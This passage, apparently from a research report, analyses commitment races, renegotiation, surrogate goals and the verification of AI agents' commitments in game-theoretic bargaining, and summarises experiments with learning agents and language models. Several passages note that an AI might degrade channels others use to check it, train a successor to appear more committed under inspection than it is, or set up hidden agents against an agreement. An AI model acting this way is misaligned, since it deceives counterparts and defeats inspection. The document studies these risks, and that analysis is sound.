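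An agent that can announce its program first may influence what the other submits. According to DiGiovanni, unpublished work suggests that the core of the argument holds even if the agents don't commit simultaneously, but researchers still need to check this carefully. The model also leaves out the possibility that advanced AIs might base their commitments on the beliefs or decision theory that led a counterpart to its commitment.

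A second assumption is that if A is willing to renegotiate, it must be certain that a counterpart who refuses to renegotiate won't bargain harder because of A's willingness. The argument for this is that bargaining harder would disqualify the counterpart from the fallback without making A concede more.

DiGiovanni reports an objection from James Faville and Lukas Finnveden, who pointed out that the argument relies on agents responding to the details of each other's programs. An agent that fears exploitation might avoid learning those details, for reasons like those that discourage looking first, and respond only to whether a counterpart renegotiates at all. If it believed that agents who renegotiate tend to be soft bargainers, it might demand more from all of them. DiGiovanni leaves this for further research and has no full reply to it.

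Finnveden also objects to the programs that DiGiovanni and colleagues constructed. These offer the fallback to any counterpart that uses the same general method, even one that bargains harder because of the offer, so such a counterpart has little to lose. DiGiovanni agrees that the programs need to be reworked and thinks it would be simple to withhold the fallback from counterparts that respond this way. Nobody has yet formally confirmed that the result holds for the reworked programs.

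Each agent also has to verify what the other would have done in other circumstances. A's program has to verify that B would also have demanded 80% if A had kept its original policy. In a program game, it can do this by reading or running B's code. If B is a trained AI system, or one that goes on thinking before it makes a demand, there may be no reliable way to check. Earlier work by Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, offers a partial way around this for some safe Pareto improvements, using commitments the other side can verify afterward.

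### Cheaper collisions and larger demands

Most of these programs reduce the damage from collisions but don't make the agents' demands compatible. They can backfire if agents respond by demanding more, just as insured people may take more risks.

The game of Chicken shows how serious this could be. Suppose the drivers know that renegotiation will replace the crash with something milder, and both play the symmetric equilibrium of the new game. The table gives the results when a driver's payoff is 1 for winning and −1 for swerving alone.

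| Payoff to each driver in a crash | Chance that each goes straight | Chance of a crash | Average payoff | Average payoff if each still went straight 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10% | 1% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −5 | 20% | 4% | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| −2 | 50% | 25% | −0.5 | −0.02 |
| −1 | 100% | 100% | −1 | −0.01 |

Making crashes milder leaves both drivers worse off in this equilibrium, because they crash so much more often. In the bottom row, which corresponds to the Pareto meet minimum, a driver loses no more by crashing than by swerving, and so might as well go straight.

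This is consistent with the theorem, which compares programs while holding fixed an agent's beliefs about its counterpart. Given those beliefs, a driver loses nothing by accepting a milder crash. The theorem doesn't imply that drivers who all expect milder crashes will be better off than drivers who don't.

Milder crashes are much more useful if the drivers crash by mistake. If each is sure the other will swerve, both will go straight however bad a crash would be, and replacing −10 with −1 leaves each 9 points better off. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to misjudge each other in this way quite easily, so the programs could still do a lot of good. But estimating their value would require finding out how much more agents demand when they know a fallback exists.

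DiGiovanni describes two conditions agents might impose on each other to prevent this. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made if its counterpart hadn't joined the renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't join. An agent that demands 60% from everyone satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known there would be no renegotiation to fall back on.

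The drivers in the table meet the first condition but not the second. They choose simultaneously, so neither can react to what the other submits, but both have already taken the milder crash into account. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each agent willing to renegotiate. Researchers disagree about whether agents would also insist on foreknowledge independence, and DiGiovanni says that the precise argument for it is unclear.

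### Improvements that preserve incentives

Another way to avoid larger demands is to improve all the outcomes in proportion, not just the crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld do this with a token game, in which the players commit to choose symbolic moves and then act in the real game according to the result. Their example is a version of Chicken in which both players gain in most outcomes.

| Symbolic moves | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
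|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Daring is still worthwhile only for a player who thinks the other is more than five sixths likely to swerve. The players should therefore dare exactly as often as before, and nobody has to know how often that is.

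The improvement is possible because player 2 has another option, which is worth 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2. Player 2 would never choose it in the original game, since swerving is always better. In the token game, player 2 can commit to it in return for a share of the 8. When both players dare, they hold a lottery between a real crash and both swerving. To produce the payoffs in the table, the lottery must end in a real crash with probability 5/12, so this arrangement reduces real crashes but doesn't eliminate them.

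The method works only when there is some unused gain to share. When two players divide 100, splits of 60–40 and 40–60 both use everything, so no proportional change can leave both splits alone and improve a collision, even if the players can pay each other or destroy some of their own payoff. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can remove this limit in almost any game where the players' total payoff varies, if the players sell that party a contract whose value depends on the symbolic moves. In randomly generated games, they also found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common and much larger.

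### Surrogate goals

An agent can also make conflict less harmful by changing what its counterparts threaten. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggested that an agent adopt an extra goal, meaningless in itself, so that threats target that goal instead of something valuable.

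Suppose B can threaten to destroy A's factory, and carrying out the threat would cost B 10. A builds a successor that objects to the existence of a certain platinum sphere as strongly as to the loss of the factory, and that would give in equally often to a threat to make the sphere. If making the sphere costs B only 9, B will prefer that threat. B can demand as much as before and succeed as often, but if A's successor refuses, B makes a harmless sphere instead of destroying the factory.

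Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies one obstacle: the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. If the sphere is unexpectedly expensive to make, B may threaten the factory after all. DiGiovanni suggests that A can compensate B by conceding to the surrogate threat as readily as to a somewhat more damaging threat against the factory. This makes the surrogate threat more attractive to B, but it also gives B a slightly better deal.

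Surrogate goals may make it easier to verify what an agent would otherwise have done. A could hand the negotiation to the successor and let others verify the successor's new goal, instead of having to prove that its own demands haven't changed. DiGiovanni suggests this as something to investigate. The timing would probably matter. A successor that already objects to the sphere has a reason to avoid reckless demands that might lead B to make it. If A makes its demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards, it can be reckless without risking anything it cares about.

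### Choosing an improvement, and whether to use one

There is usually more than one safe Pareto improvement, and the agents may disagree about which to adopt. In the territorial dispute, A might accept only the lottery that gives it a 70% chance, and B might accept only a lottery that gives each country a 50% chance. Either lottery would leave both countries better off than fighting, but they will fight anyway if neither gives way. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

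The Pareto meet minimum solves part of the problem. Each side can add the outcomes on its own line without agreeing on a fair compromise, and the two lines always meet. The players do need a common rule for picking an outcome when their sets overlap at several points, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that this is no harder than agreeing on a programming language. A player that prefers a different rule can get that rule's results by changing the set it announces, so neither has a reason to fight over the rule. The players still have to bargain over outcomes above the minimum, which in the meeting example means everything between (1, 1) and the efficient edge.

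Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, and DiGiovanni's agenda restates the point. Suppose two people have representatives who would play Chicken for them, and they find new instructions that are better for both than telling the representatives to play the game. The usual proofs compare the new instructions only with the original ones, so they don't show that the new instructions are better than every alternative. One person could instead tell their representative to act as though crashes were harmless, in the hope that the other side would swerve.

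The 2024 theorem narrows this gap because it applies to any program a player might want to submit, including a reckless one. The player does at least as well by adding the fallback to that program. Oesterheld has discussed another approach, in which an agent adopts the surrogate goal before considering other commitments. This could work if the agent can keep the two decisions separate, but an agent that expects to adopt the goal may change its other plans before it does so.

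### A waiting period before commitments bind

A different proposal would prevent some collisions by changing the system on which agents register their commitments. Each commitment would remain provisional for a fixed time, during which the agent could withdraw it. The system would also record who registered first.

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. Each driver's payoff is −100 in a crash, 10 for going straight while the other swerves, and −20 for swerving while the other goes straight. Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob registers the same commitment before he has seen hers. Ordinarily they would crash. If there is a one-minute waiting period before commitments become binding, both have time to discover the conflict and decide whether to withdraw.

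Each driver submits a sealed final decision before the minute ends and reveals it afterwards. Only Bob, who registered later, may make his decision depend on the other driver's. If Alice keeps her commitment, he does best to withdraw his, because he then loses 20 instead of 100. If she withdraws, he can go straight and win. Alice can work this out, so she keeps her commitment and they avoid a crash.

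The seals prevent a second race, in which each driver hurries to decide before the other. If Bob could show Alice that he had irrevocably decided to go straight, he might frighten her into withdrawing. The proposal therefore lets anyone who learns a decision too early cancel the commitment. Another rule lets the drivers improve on the result. Bob could offer that if Alice stops, he will also stop, publicly admit that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

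This does more than reduce the damage from a crash, but it gives a large advantage to whoever registers first. In the demand game, Alice could register a demand for 99 and expect Bob to withdraw any incompatible demand. The agents would still race to be first, though the loser would survive. They might also bind themselves outside the system, or announce a decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it under seal. An agent that expects many future encounters might crash deliberately to gain a reputation for never withdrawing. The rules can prevent collisions only if agents find it harder to make credible commitments elsewhere.

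### Results still missing

The 2024 result still needs a proof for programs that withdraw the fallback from more aggressive counterparts. It would also help to know whether the guarantee holds when agents respond to crude signs, such as whether a counterpart renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni and colleagues assumed that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, but they expect that researchers could relax this assumption by using programs that disclose private information under agreed conditions.

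The most important missing result is for encounters in which one side commits first. Suppose Alice publishes a renegotiation program, and Bob reads it before writing his own. He would have demanded 60% without the fallback, but because the fallback makes a collision less bad for him, he writes a program that demands 80% from everybody. Alice's program compares how Bob's program responds to her original policy and to her renegotiation program. It finds a demand of 80% in both cases, so it allows him the fallback. To detect that he raised his demand, it would need information about what he would have written if he had read something else.

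A counterexample to the result would be a dispute in which Alice, with reasonable beliefs about Bob, does better by publishing her demand without the fallback. A proof would have to show that she never does, perhaps because she can limit the fallback so strictly that Bob gains nothing by raising his demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues also mention that Alice's decision to offer renegotiation might reveal private information to Bob. If the proof works only for the agent that commits first, agents would have a new reason to hurry, even if they only want to commit to a safer way of disagreeing.

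## What it costs to verify a commitment and how that changes its value

Conditional commitments work only if each side can check what the other has committed to, and even a commitment to a simple demand influences only a counterpart who can confirm it. Checking takes time and money, and the result is sometimes wrong. In theory, even a tiny cost or chance of error can eliminate the advantage of committing first, though in laboratory experiments people who commit first mostly keep that advantage.

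### When the check is slightly unreliable

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees exactly what it did. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the order of moves but dropped the assumption that the second player sees the first move exactly. The game below is of the kind Bagwell had in mind. The leader chooses a row, then the follower chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first. The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, economists whose models of competing firms resemble this game.

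| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower always does best by matching the leader. If the follower can see the leader's choice, the leader plays S, the follower matches, and the leader gets 5. If they choose at the same time, the leader does better with C whatever the follower does, so both play C and get 4. The first-mover advantage is therefore 1.

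Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to play S, the follower would know this without the report, so it would dismiss any report of C as a mistake and play S regardless. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6. In the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes, both play C and the leader gets 4. Bagwell found that noise has this effect however small it is.

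Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. They showed that Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. In this equilibrium, if reports are wrong with probability ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of C. The leader's average payoff is 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

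This works because the leader plays C just often enough to make a report of C as likely to be true as false. The follower then has a reason to pay attention to reports, which gives the leader a reason to play S most of the time.

| Chance of a wrong report | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a report of C | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 | 2.01 |
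| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 | 2.10 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.50 | 2.25 |

If reports are wrong more than 25% of the time, this equilibrium disappears and both players choose C. The leader's payoff falls to 4 and the follower's rises to 4. A follower would therefore much prefer a channel too unreliable to be useful, which gives an AI another reason to close or degrade the channels through which it could learn about others' commitments.

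For noise below 25%, Bagwell's equilibrium and the randomized one both exist, and it isn't obvious which agents would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select equilibria predicts the randomized one. But Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag found that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied lead to the outcome without a first-mover advantage, according to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (2014). That finding may be the better guide to agents that acquire their habits through training.

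Bagwell's leader has to commit to an action it would rather not take once the follower's choice is settled. The leader doesn't have this problem in Chicken or the Nash demand game. In Chicken, for example, a driver who expects the other to swerve does best by going straight. The outcome in which the leader wins is therefore an equilibrium with or without noise. With noise, the outcome in which the leader swerves is also an equilibrium, because a follower convinced that the leader will swerve can dismiss a blurry glimpse of the leader throwing out its steering wheel as an error. When checks are unreliable, the result in these games therefore depends on what each side expected beforehand.

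### When the follower has to pay to look

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Várdy, 2004) studies a follower who can pay to see the leader's choice perfectly and otherwise learns nothing. If the leader doesn't randomize, a follower in equilibrium already knows what the leader will do, so the follower won't pay even a cent to look. The leader knows this and plays the Cournot action, C.

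Randomizing can preserve the leader's advantage here, as it can with noise. Suppose that looking lowers the follower's payoff by k in the game above. In one equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability 1 − k and C with probability k, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays S. A follower that doesn't look loses 1 whenever the leader has played C, for an average loss of k, so it does equally well by looking. The leader gets 5 by playing S. It also gets 5 on average by playing C, since it gets 4 if the follower looks and 6 otherwise. The leader therefore keeps its whole advantage as long as k is no more than 0.5. Above that, the follower never looks and the leader has no advantage.

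In some games, the leader can't preserve its advantage by randomizing. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) models rivals, such as two lobbying groups, that each decide how much effort to spend on winning a prize. Effort can take any value, and for any given expectation about the other side's effort, each side has exactly one best amount. The leader therefore chooses its best amount instead of randomizing, so the follower can predict it and never pays to look. Any observation cost, however small, then eliminates the value of moving first.

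Morgan and Várdy found that the value of commitment survives if the follower can pay to see the result of the leader's effort instead of the effort itself. For example, a long jumper may know exactly how hard a rival will try and still want to see how far the rival jumps. Similarly, a counterpart could predict that an AI will train its successor to be a tough bargainer and still have a reason to pay for tests of the finished successor, because the results of training are uncertain.

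In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Várdy (2013) extended the negative result to standard models of firms that compete on quantity or price. They also found that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, as in one model where players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

Followers can often choose how closely to observe a leader's move. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) models a follower who can buy a more or less accurate signal of the leader's move, with perfect accuracy prohibitively expensive. If the leader is the favorite to win and modest accuracy is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which the leader randomizes and does better than it would under perfect observation. A leader that doesn't randomize gains nothing by moving first. Pelosse suggests that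 the leader could randomize by delegating its choice to a trustworthy party, and an AI might find this easier than a lobbying group would.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the negative results are fragile because they require the follower to be absolutely certain of what the leader will do. Suppose the leader in Bagwell's game means to play S but plays C by mistake 5% of the time, and that reports are wrong 1% of the time. A report of C is then true about 84% of the time, so the follower should act on it. This makes S the leader's best choice, and neither player needs to randomize. The follower would also give up as much as 0.05 in payoff to see the leader's move perfectly. Since AIs will rarely be certain of what a rival will do, small flaws in verification probably won't make commitments worthless.

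Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also distinguish a follower who chooses whether to look from one who can't help sometimes seeing the leader's choice. In Bagwell's game, if the follower can't help seeing the choice more than half the time, the leader does best to play S, even if the follower would have preferred not to know. An AI that can show a counterpart proof of its commitment is therefore in a stronger position than one that has to wait for the counterpart to inspect it.

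### What people do when observation is imperfect

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure as the one above. Three groups of 40 each played a different version for five rounds, with a new partner every round. In the first version, followers saw the leader's choice. In the other two, they received a report of it that was wrong 1% of the time in one version and 10% in the other, with a draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips determining whether each report was true. Another 22 students played the 10% version for ten rounds.

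| Chance of a wrong report | Leaders who chose S in the first round | Leaders who chose S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When 10% of reports were wrong, leaders were at first reluctant to choose S, as Bagwell's result would suggest, but they learned that followers mostly believed the reports. In the versions with noise, followers who received a report of S played C in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders in the ten-round version earned an average of about 4.3 marks when they chose S and 3.8 when they chose C. Oddly, leaders in the final round chose S less often when followers could see perfectly than when reports were wrong 1% of the time, and Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders were bored. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability*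 (2000), covered four levels of signal quality and again found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

Other experiments suggest that the size of the flaw in observation matters. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, found that leaders kept their advantage when followers could observe their choice at low cost and lost it when the cost was high. Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, studied followers who saw either the leader's exact choice or nothing. Leaders gained more when followers were more likely to see their choices, but they gained less than theory predicts.

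People may not check a commitment even when they can do so for free. Poulsen describes an experiment with Tan in which one player committed to a minimum acceptable offer, and the other could see this minimum at no cost before making an offer. Many chose not to look and offered half. An AI that commits to a large demand can't assume that its counterpart will check just because checking is easy.

### How much proof a demand needs

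In a dispute over shares, a larger demand requires better proof. Suppose A claims to have bound itself to demanding D out of 100. If the claim is false, A will settle for 50 when B insists on an even split. If it's true, insisting leads to a collision and B gets nothing. B can instead give way and take 100 − D, which is better for B when the chance that A is bound is above (D − 50)/50, a threshold that rises with D.

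The last column of the table applies this to a case where one in five agents making the claim is really bound, the others all try to fake the proof, and the check always passes a genuine commitment.

| A's demand | B gives way if the chance that A is bound is above | Share of fakes that the check can miss before B stops giving way |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 100% |
| 70 | 40% | 38% |
| 80 | 60% | 17% |
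| 90 | 80% | 6% |
| 99 | 98% | 0.5% |

A demand of 60 needs almost no proof in this example, because B gives up little by believing it. A demand of 99 needs a check that catches 199 of every 200 fakes. Worse verification therefore lowers the largest demand that can succeed before it removes the motive to commit altogether. If no agent could bind itself, or none believed that others had, even a demand of 60 would fail.

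Weaker proof is enough when a collision is worse. If B would lose 60 in a collision on top of its share, it should give way to a demand of 80 once the chance that A is bound exceeds 27%, instead of 60%. In disputes where a collision means war, agents may have a motive to commit even though nobody can verify commitments well.

### What there is to check in an AI agent

A human negotiator who signs a public pledge is one person with one reputation, but an AI may run as many copies, send other agents to act for it, and change after an inspection. To be confident that the AI will stick to a demand, another party would have to confirm that the commitment binds its copies and the agents acting for it, and that later changes won't undo it.

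| What B needs to know | What can help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which code and weights A is running | Secure hardware that proves which program is running | How the weights will behave when keeping the commitment is costly |
| What A has told its subagents | Signed logs of instructions | Messages outside the log, and how subagents interpret their instructions |
| That A won't change later | Hardware that runs only an approved program | Whether A or its operators can switch to another machine |
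| That no other agent will act for A | Records of A's computing power and assets | Agents that A set up earlier or elsewhere |
| That A will act on the commitment | Tests and interpretability | Situations unlike the tests |

A weakness in any row can make the whole commitment doubtful. If B were 95% sure of each of the five, and the uncertainties were independent, B would be 77% sure that the commitment was real. By the formula above, A could then demand up to 88. At 80% each, B would be only 33% sure, and A could demand no more than 66.

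The first row is the easiest to verify. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that isolate a program even from the computer's owner. These can give outsiders cryptographic proof that a particular program is running on genuine secure hardware. They can also confirm a model's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights. The paper cites a 2024 measurement that running language models this way on Nvidia's Hopper chips slows them by no more than 7%, a slowdown that would be trivial for most high-stakes negotiations.

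Researchers have still extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns, and by exploiting the way processors run instructions in advance. A bigger limitation is that the proof covers a program on a machine, not everything an AI might do. A fingerprint shows that the weights are the ones B inspected, but B still has to work out how they will behave. The proof also can't rule out an unrestricted copy running somewhere else.

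Verification may also require A to reveal secrets to a rival, a problem that secure hardware could reduce. Schlegel and Sun study agents that can prove they will forget what they have learned. An inspecting program could read A's code inside the secure environment, report only whether it contains the commitment, and delete everything else. A would also have less to fear from being inspected before a deal was certain. But proof of deletion would not rule out B learning the same secrets from another source.

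The essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* considers how AIs might verify each other's intentions directly. Early work on AI safety often imagined agents whose source code was simple enough for other agents to read, but systems built by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. The essay points out that scientists still can't fully explain the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons, even though they have a complete map of its neural connections.

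AIs might later redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, so that others would trust their commitments. If so, commitments would be weak among early systems and stronger among their successors. But an inspection of the redesigned AI could miss changes it had made in the world beforehand, such as setting up an agent to act against the agreement.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, can give some evidence of a model's intentions. The probes mentioned earlier may be more informative than a model's own announcement, since models sometimes fail to do what they announce. But even if A is thinking about its commitment, A may still drop it when there is a lot to gain. A also has a reason to train its successor to look more committed under inspection than the successor really is. It's even harder to verify what A would have done in other circumstances,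 as renegotiation programs require.

Instructions to subagents may be easier to verify, particularly if they are short and the subagent controls the resource in dispute. A human experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, which Poulsen describes, gives some idea of what verifiable instructions could achieve. Players who had to respond to an offer hired delegates to bargain for them, under pay contracts that the other side could see and nobody could renegotiate. Responders' share of the money rose from 39.2% to 48.8%, though none chose the extreme contract that would be best in theory. An AI would similarly have to show the other side its instructions and prove that it couldn't change them, including by sending new ones through another channel.

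The most convincing commitments might rely on simple automatic mechanisms outside the AI's mind. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses such mechanisms, including the nuclear control systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to respond to sensor readings alone. An AI could similarly transfer a resource to a short program that releases it only under a deal giving the AI at least 60%. The other party could read the whole program, and secure hardware could prove that the program was running. This would work for computing power or money that the program controls, but not for a promise to fight a war.

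If agents can't check each other, they could build a more capable system to judge them. The essay suggests that several AIs could build this arbitrator together, so that none could secretly bias it. It would need far more computing power than the agents it judged, and might use more resources than the deals it made possible were worth. Relying on existing trust would take fewer resources. If A and B share many components, and B and C have a long history together, B can vouch for A to C and for C to A.

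### Why slow or costly checking has two opposite effects

Agents have less reason to race to commit when commitments are harder to verify. But slower verification also gives both sides more time to commit before either can see what the other has done. Which effect is larger depends on the length of the delay.

Suppose A can bind itself to 60 today. B will bind itself to 60 at a random time in the next 100 days, unless it has confirmed A's commitment by then, in which case it will take 40. If confirmation takes 10 days, there is a 10% chance that B commits before confirming A's commitment, causing a collision. A gets 54 on average by committing, but only 40 by waiting for B to commit and taking what is left. If confirmation takes 30 days, A still gets 42 on average by committing, and the chance of a collision is 30%. If it takes 40 days, A would get only 36 on average by committing, so it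 waits and there is no collision.

The danger in this example therefore grows until the delay reaches 33 days, then disappears. If a collision left A another 60 worse off, A would stop committing at a delay of 17 days, and the chance of a collision would never exceed one in six. Cutting a 60-day delay to 30 days would increase the danger in the original example, or in one with a slightly milder collision, because A would start committing again. Cutting the delay from 30 days to one would make collisions rare.

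A decides whether to commit based on how long it expects B to take to verify the commitment, but the chance of a collision depends on how long B actually takes. If A expects B to need 10 days and B needs 50, A commits and collides with B half the time. Underestimating how long verification takes is therefore more dangerous than verification that everyone knows is slow.

Financial costs work similarly. If checking costs B more than the answer could save it, B won't check, and A has little reason to commit. A might still commit if it wrongly believes B will pay. A could also pay for the check, which removes B's financial reason not to look and gives A more reason to commit.

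If verification were instant and took no resources, it would prevent collisions in the example, but both sides would still race to commit because A would always get 60 by committing first. B could avoid many collisions with fewer resources if A announced its commitment at once and B finished checking before deciding. But A could then stall B with false announcements, so this would work only if B lost little by waiting or could penalize A for lying.

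### Measurements that would show which effect is larger

Researchers would first need to measure how often checks fail against agents that try to deceive the inspectors. One team could build some agents that are really bound to a demand and others that only appear to be, and a second team could try to tell them apart using hardware proofs, logs and interpretability tools. The fakes should be allowed to use copies, subagents and changes made after the inspection. The share of fakes that passed would limit how large a demand a commitment could support, as in the table above.

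The researchers should also record how long each check takes, what resources it uses, including computing power, and what secrets it reveals. The delay matters only relative to how quickly the other side commits. A check that takes a day is fast enough for two companies negotiating over a year, but useless between AIs that bind themselves within minutes of learning about a dispute.

A bargaining experiment could then vary the accuracy, price and delay of verification separately. AI agents would divide a resource and could bind themselves at any time. They would know the true delay in some versions and have to estimate it in others. The experimenters would record how often agents committed, how much they demanded and how often two commitments collided. If faster verification led to more commitments but fewer collisions, the shorter period of ignorance would matter more than the stronger motive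 to race. If collisions also increased, the stronger motive would matter more. Since the effect can reverse as the delay changes, the delays tested would need to range from almost nothing to longer than the whole negotiation.

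## How learning agents behave when offered binding commitments

Researchers have offered artificial agents several kinds of binding commitment, and the agents have often learned to use them. Most of these experiments used social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone is better off if all cooperate. Commitments help both sides in such games, but in a dispute over how to divide something, they help one side at the other's expense. No published experiment appears to have let two AI agents bind themselves to conflicting demands.

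### Learners that could bind themselves only by agreement

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so a player gains nothing by binding itself to cooperate unconditionally. It needs a commitment that takes effect only if the other player cooperates too.

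The agents in this study were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns through trial and error to earn rewards. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw what the others had proposed, and accepted or rejected the combined plan. If everyone accepted, the environment carried out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chose its own action. The training method let each agent consider how its proposals would affect whether the others accepted.

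In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and accept it almost every time. When no plan was in force, they learned to defect. Independent learners without a commitment device and learners that could write contracts to pay each other also ended up defecting. Adding a mediator that tried to maximize the total payoff worked better, but not as well as the voluntary plans. Results were similar in a game on a line of squares, where each step toward the other player's end raised an agent's payoff by 1 and lowered the other's by 2. Only the agents with voluntary plans gradually learned to stay back.

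The method also worked in larger groups. In a game where 2, 3, 5 or 10 agents could contribute to a shared pool, they accepted the combined plan more than 99% of the time. Training for this game included an added penalty for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than without an agreement. This should make lopsided proposals less common, so the high acceptance rate is little evidence of how the agents would bargain over shares.

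One of the games, called "purely conflicting", still offers both sides a gain. Each player can yield or insist. If only one yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agents couldn't find an acceptable plan for a single round. When Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns. Over 16 rounds, taking turns gives each player a total of 8, if later rounds count as much as earlier ones. Two players who divide 100 once have no such surplus to share.

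These agents also couldn't make incompatible commitments, because a proposal wasn't binding until everyone accepted it. An agent that asked for too much would only lose the chance of a deal in that round. The experiments therefore show that learners can discover useful agreements, but they leave out the conflicting commitments that make a commitment race harmful.

### Language models that wrote their own contracts

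In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models design commitments as well as decide whether to accept them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas in every combination of partners and were told to maximize their own points.

In one condition, each player proposed a contract that set payments based on the players' actions. In another, each proposed a mediator, a third party to which players could delegate their decisions. The mediator's plan was public and could depend on how many players delegated to it. The players voted on the proposals, then played the game with the winning proposal available.

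The table gives average scores, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results for a simulated population where successful models became more common.

| Condition | Average score | Score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No device | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
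| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Most models defected almost all the time without a commitment device, so their success with contracts didn't come from a general habit of cooperating. They usually explained their choices in terms of their own gains. In most games, at least one proposal won every participant's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and players accepted the winning contracts even more often.

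The models didn't gain equally from contracts, however. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated without side payments. Claude averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. These scores don't necessarily reflect how hard each model bargained over the terms. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, and its score rose to 0.80 as the models that occasionally defected became less common. But contracts can affect both whether players achieve a gain and how they divide it, so an experiment on how players divide gains would need to measure the two effects separately.

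Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can bind itself to side payments without the other's consent. Later researchers therefore often studied contracts that both sides must accept. That requirement makes sense when the goal is cooperation, but it prevents players from committing before a counterpart has agreed to anything.

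### Models that submitted programs

In program games, an agent can bind itself without asking permission by submitting code that will make its decisions. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write programs that received each other's code as input. Each pair of programs played ten rounds of a game, then the agents saw each other's code and the results and wrote new programs. Each contest repeated this cycle ten times, and the researchers ran each contest ten times.

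The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect colored coins on a grid. A player gets 1 for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of that color. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to use deception where it helped.

The deceptive agents did little better than their opponents, and agents of every type generally earned most against the cooperative ones. In a simulation where successful types spread, plain payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma either cooperative or deceptive agents could become established. The ability to read a counterpart's code didn't guarantee that cooperative agents would prevail.

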